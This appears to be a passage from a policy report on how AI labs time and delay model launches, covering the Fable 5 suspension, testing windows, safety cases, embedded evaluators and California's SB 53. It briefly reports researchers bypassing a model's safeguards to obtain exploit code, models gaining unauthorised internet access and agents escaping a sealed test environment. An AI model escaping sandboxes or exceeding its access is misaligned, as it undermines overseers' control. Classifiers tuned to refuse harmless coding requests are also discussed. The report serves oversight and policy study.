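Anthropic's internal records could show whether risk or a lack of computing capacity delayed the release. If the company had enough accelerators for a wide release in April and still chose to wait, risk was the deciding reason. If the safeguards were ready weeks before June and Anthropic held the launch until new capacity arrived, the lack of capacity caused at least that part of the delay. It would also help to know how much Anthropic reduced the cost of running the model before releasing it.

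Anthropic evidently had accelerators for its own use of the model. It wrote in its risk report on Mythos Preview that staff were using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work. This fits either explanation for withholding the model, because a company can trust its employees more than the public not to misuse it or, if short of hardware, may prefer to use its best model for its own research.

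Concern about cyberattacks is the better-supported reason for restricting Mythos, since it explains both the choice of partners in April and the two versions in June. The cost of serving the model probably also affected the timing. Anthropic's drafts are much stronger evidence of this than OpenAI's memo.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order immediately barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

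According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic considered this a minor failure. It tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5 from its smallest and cheapest line, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and the government took the report more seriously.

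Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and stops the main model from answering them. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic didn't estimate the suspension's cost in its account, but the method used earlier for a launch delay gives a rough figure. For a company of Anthropic's size in mid-2026, a model that raised revenue by 2% would have added about $48 million over 19 days, and one that raised it by 10% would have added about $239 million. The accelerators were probably used for other work, because Anthropic kept selling its older models and runs its chips as a shared pool.

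A shortage of computing capacity did affect the terms of Fable 5's return. Subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it separately. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed this plan to concerns about capacity. Anthropic then dropped the plan and included the model in its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July. Willison thought competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free enough accelerators.

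### Time pressure in testing

Anthropic has acknowledged that a tight schedule can make tests worse. Its original policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, it wrote, staff had been concentrating on frequent tests rather than on more thorough ones and better methods. The deadline came from a safety rule, so requiring more frequent tests can leave less time to do them well.

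Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether AI helps people do dangerous biological work. The results remained ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Waiting for one could delay a launch by much more than the two weeks that OpenAI's testers might have wanted for GPT-4o.

According to hugobowne, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use Mythos, the first time it had done this for a model. The reviewers wanted to make sure Mythos wouldn't damage internal systems. A day is very little time to study a new model, but this review was in addition to the tests before release.

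Anthropic may also have been late with its safety documents. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic treated 7 April as the deployment date, but early-access customers were already trying the model by 26 March. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a small trial isn't a public deployment.

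In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. It also made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. This let Anthropic release the model earlier, before it could reliably distinguish every safe request from a dangerous one, but customers got more unnecessary refusals.

### The pauses of August

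On 14 August, Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary because its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, Axios reported. The company had already disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. Anthropic had accidentally given the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment.

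On 31 August, Anthropic announced in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also moved staff as part of the effort.

The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic had said in mid-August that it could continue if it followed its safeguards, and its later measures stopped some kinds of testing and training, not all work on its best models. But a reader of the first statement could easily have concluded that Anthropic saw no need to stop anything. The accidental internet access also showed why the condition mattered, since written safeguards don't help if staff set up a test incorrectly.

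These measures probably left few accelerators idle. Evaluations use relatively little hardware, and a company can often continue an RL run with only the safer tasks. The six-week postponement of pretraining that Anthropic announced in November affects a much larger block of linked chips. Anthropic can use some of them to serve customers, but its next flagship model will probably be ready later, and no rule in its current policy appears to have required that delay.

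## Rules that give safety reviewers time and power to delay

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run voluntarily. A binding rule matters most when a company doesn't want to wait. Regulators, AI companies and their critics have adopted or proposed several such rules. A rule that wouldn't have changed any launch since 2022 probably won't help much with the next one.

### A minimum time for testing

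Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to give a model's testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and test methods, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. A company that allowed 12 days would have to defend that choice, but it wouldn't automatically have broken its promise.

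Testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning where appropriate, engineers to fix faulty tests, and enough computing power to repeat long tests. OpenAI's Superalignment team would have welcomed an enforceable promise of computing power, but the promise here covers tests of particular models, not long-term research.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. They can skip this step if the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or safer. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences, and it must have no known features that materially increase the risk. They can also go ahead without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but they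 must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

Four weeks of testing would probably have delayed the launch of GPT-4o from 13 May 2024 to early June, long after the Google conference that OpenAI wanted to upstage. The Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, so testing might have produced the disputed persuasion result while OpenAI could still launch the earlier version instead. OpenAI could have tried to avoid outside evaluation by arguing that GPT-4o only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, though its new voice abilities would have weakened that argument.

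The effect on o3 is less certain. Four weeks would have nearly doubled the 15 days METR had with the model. But under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories only have to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and they can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. OpenAI could therefore have kept its launch date by starting a four-week METR evaluation earlier, on an unfinished version. The EU's rules would not have covered Microsoft's test in India, because they apply to models offered in Europe.

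The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after all three events. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

A fixed review period can pass without anyone learning anything. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the company's August 2026 pause but argued that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than a set delay, The Next Web reported. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users supports her argument, since OpenAI could have run the same misleading A/B test for another month. The Code avoids part of this problem by tying the time to the work testers need to do. A minimum is also harder for managers to bargain down in the last week before a launch.

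Anthropic's new waiting period is closer to the kind of delay Toner criticised. Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier in research to make later models more capable until 14 days after training it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law with a similar waiting period, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* puts at 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results. Neither rule would delay a public release, so neither would have delayed any of the earlier launches.

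### Who can stop a launch

More time helps only if someone can act on what the testers find. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under Delaware's terms, the committee can order safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The directors of the business must also decide safety and security questions based only on OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Taken literally, this would stop them from rejecting a delay because idle accelerators cost too much. But executives,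 who make most launch decisions, are not bound by this rule.

OpenAI set up the committee two weeks after it launched GPT-4o, so o1 is a better test of the committee. The two members who publicly defended the o1 launch may have examined the staff's objections and found them weak, or may not have heard them in full. Either way, the committee could have delayed the launch but did not.

It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever ordered a delay. In November 2026, OpenAI described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decision and wrote that the committee may oversee such decisions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the choice to the Wall Street Journal. The public record suggests that OpenAI's managers stopped the launch, although the committee may have been involved.

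Directors can be powerful and still badly informed, as Toner and her colleagues were about Microsoft's test in India. The best remedy is for reviewers to report to the directors themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes OpenAI's advisory group as reporting to both the company's leadership and the committee. That should help, provided the committee receives the reviewers' own conclusions. Google's leaders may never have seen their reviewers' conclusions before they launched Bard.

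Some critics don't want companies to hold this power at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why the power to delay a launch needs a published standard. A company can't plan a review, or schedule other work on its accelerators, if it doesn't know what it has to prove.

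### A safety case before work continues

A safety case requires the people who want to launch a model to show that it is safe, whereas reviewers who want to delay a launch usually have to show that something is wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, so a company would also have to justify training a model.

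A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training", and divides it into smaller, testable claims. The evidence might include attempts by other models to escape the same sandbox. Readers can see if any of the smaller claims lacks evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for such documentation during RL training. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability.

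Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically, so the staff on duty wouldn't first have to justify leaving hardware idle.

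The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. They would not have applied to the decisions to launch Bard or GPT-4o. OpenAI's November policy goes further, with a safety review before each new stage, including public release.

A requirement like this would probably have delayed GPT-4o, since the safety team reportedly hadn't fully finished or verified its tests by launch day. When testers have to find a problem to stop a launch, a manager can go ahead on a preliminary judgement, but a safety case with unverified evidence would have been incomplete. For Bard, the result would have depended on who held the veto. Gennai's team might have used it to stop the launch, but Gennai reportedly overruled them.

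The team that wants to proceed also writes the safety case, and may collect only favourable evidence. OpenAI could have used good offline scores and A/B results to write a convincing case for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A safety case also cannot cover a flaw that nobody has found, such as the configuration error that let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet in September 2026.

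These are good reasons to have someone else attack the argument, as OpenAI did when it had its own agents attack its sandboxes. Outside evaluators can also read the argument and test its weakest claims. A shared standard would help them judge how much evidence is enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

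### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access can look for problems before a model is ready to launch and notice when a company skips a review.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

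The arrangement with METR is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

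OpenAI gave its four assessors narrower terms in November. Apollo Research, which also has a team of six, can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how such gaps affect its conclusions.

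METR's work at OpenAI initially focuses on misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run, a narrower subject than METR had proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. This is the part of the programme most directly relevant to whether a company listens to its testers, because Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions.

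Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In 2023, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati on Slack that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the safety board's review. An evaluator with Slack access could have seen the exchange and asked the lawyers whether they had really said the review was unnecessary. At Microsoft, an evaluator with an employee's access might have discovered the test in India while it was still running, instead of more than a year later. OpenAI's current terms would make either discovery much less likely.

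Under these arrangements, even a well-informed evaluator cannot delay a launch. The threat of publication may be enough to change an executive's mind, but only if the company doesn't control the report. According to Mowshowitz, Mikita Balesni said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left OpenAI, despite Altman's promise. A law could settle the terms in advance, and Amodei's outline includes embedded evaluators for that purpose.

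### Publication and whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they launch it, summarizing their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication requirements.

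These duties would have changed what the public knew about some launches. Under California's SB 53, xAI would have had to publish a report on Grok 4 by launch day instead of the following month, and it might have delayed the launch until the report was ready. SB 53 might not have applied to GPT-4o, whose system card was also late, because the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and GPT-4o may have used fewer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower.

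A report published only on launch day can still help safety staff, because someone has to put the results in writing by then and the law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalties are small, though, at no more than $1 million per violation. If a new model raised the revenue of a company like Anthropic in mid-2026 by 10%, the extra revenue would cover the maximum penalty in about two hours.

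The law's effect on reviews also depends on what companies put in their plans. OpenAI applies the processes in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released externally, and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. A company could face a penalty for skipping a review it promised in such a plan. That risk might have discouraged Microsoft from starting its test in India without approval.

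SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks. A company can't punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. New York's law doesn't appear to add whistleblower protections.

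SB 53's whistleblower protection covers few of the complaints that safety staff made before the launches of 2022 to 2025. Bard's bad advice on scuba diving could have killed someone, but SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. GPT-4o's testers were examining catastrophic risks, but a complaint that they had too little time isn't necessarily a report of danger.

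The protection also doesn't cover employees who tell an outside evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be less willing to talk to the evaluators it has let in. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may tell. Companies would reasonably worry about trade secrets, but the evaluators already sign confidentiality terms.

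### Making a delay cheaper

A company can reduce the cost of a delay, without giving its reviewers any new power, by keeping an approved job ready for the cluster before each review begins. Even a few idle days between jobs can cost far more than the accelerators used for the review. OpenAI did some of this planning in August 2026, when it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold.

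A developer that abandons a release can also reuse much of the training it has already paid for. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use its pretrained base model for further RL runs. Executives may find it easier to reject a finished model if they know they can retrain it.

A more ambitious idea is to write safety pauses into compute contracts. A pause clause could suspend the rent for two weeks and add two weeks to the end of the contract, much like the extension that CoreWeave's customer accepted for a late data centre. The company in the earlier example, which rents 100,000 accelerators at $4.00 an hour each, would defer $134 million in rent.

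The provider's lenders would be the main obstacle, but two weeks is only 4% of a year's rent. The provider would need to charge $4.16 an hour instead of $4.00 to earn as much in 50 weeks as in 52. A right to stop paying for three months would cost much more.

The harder problem is that such a clause would let a company save money in the short term by declaring a safety issue. A startup with more accelerators than it needed would be tempted to find one. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the issue, and the extension at the end would limit the savings. Even so, the clause probably wouldn't have changed the launches of Bard, GPT-4o or o3, because competition and launch dates explain the hurry better than GPU costs do.

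Governments could make a much longer pause affordable by changing the hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models, while manufacturers keep making chips that can only run approved ones. Data centres could still earn money from inference. Chips built for one model lose their value when a better model replaces it, but the article argues that this would happen less often during a pause. The proposal is for a global halt that could last a decade or more. Such chips would be a poor choice for a safety review of a few weeks, because the company couldn't use them to resume training afterwards.
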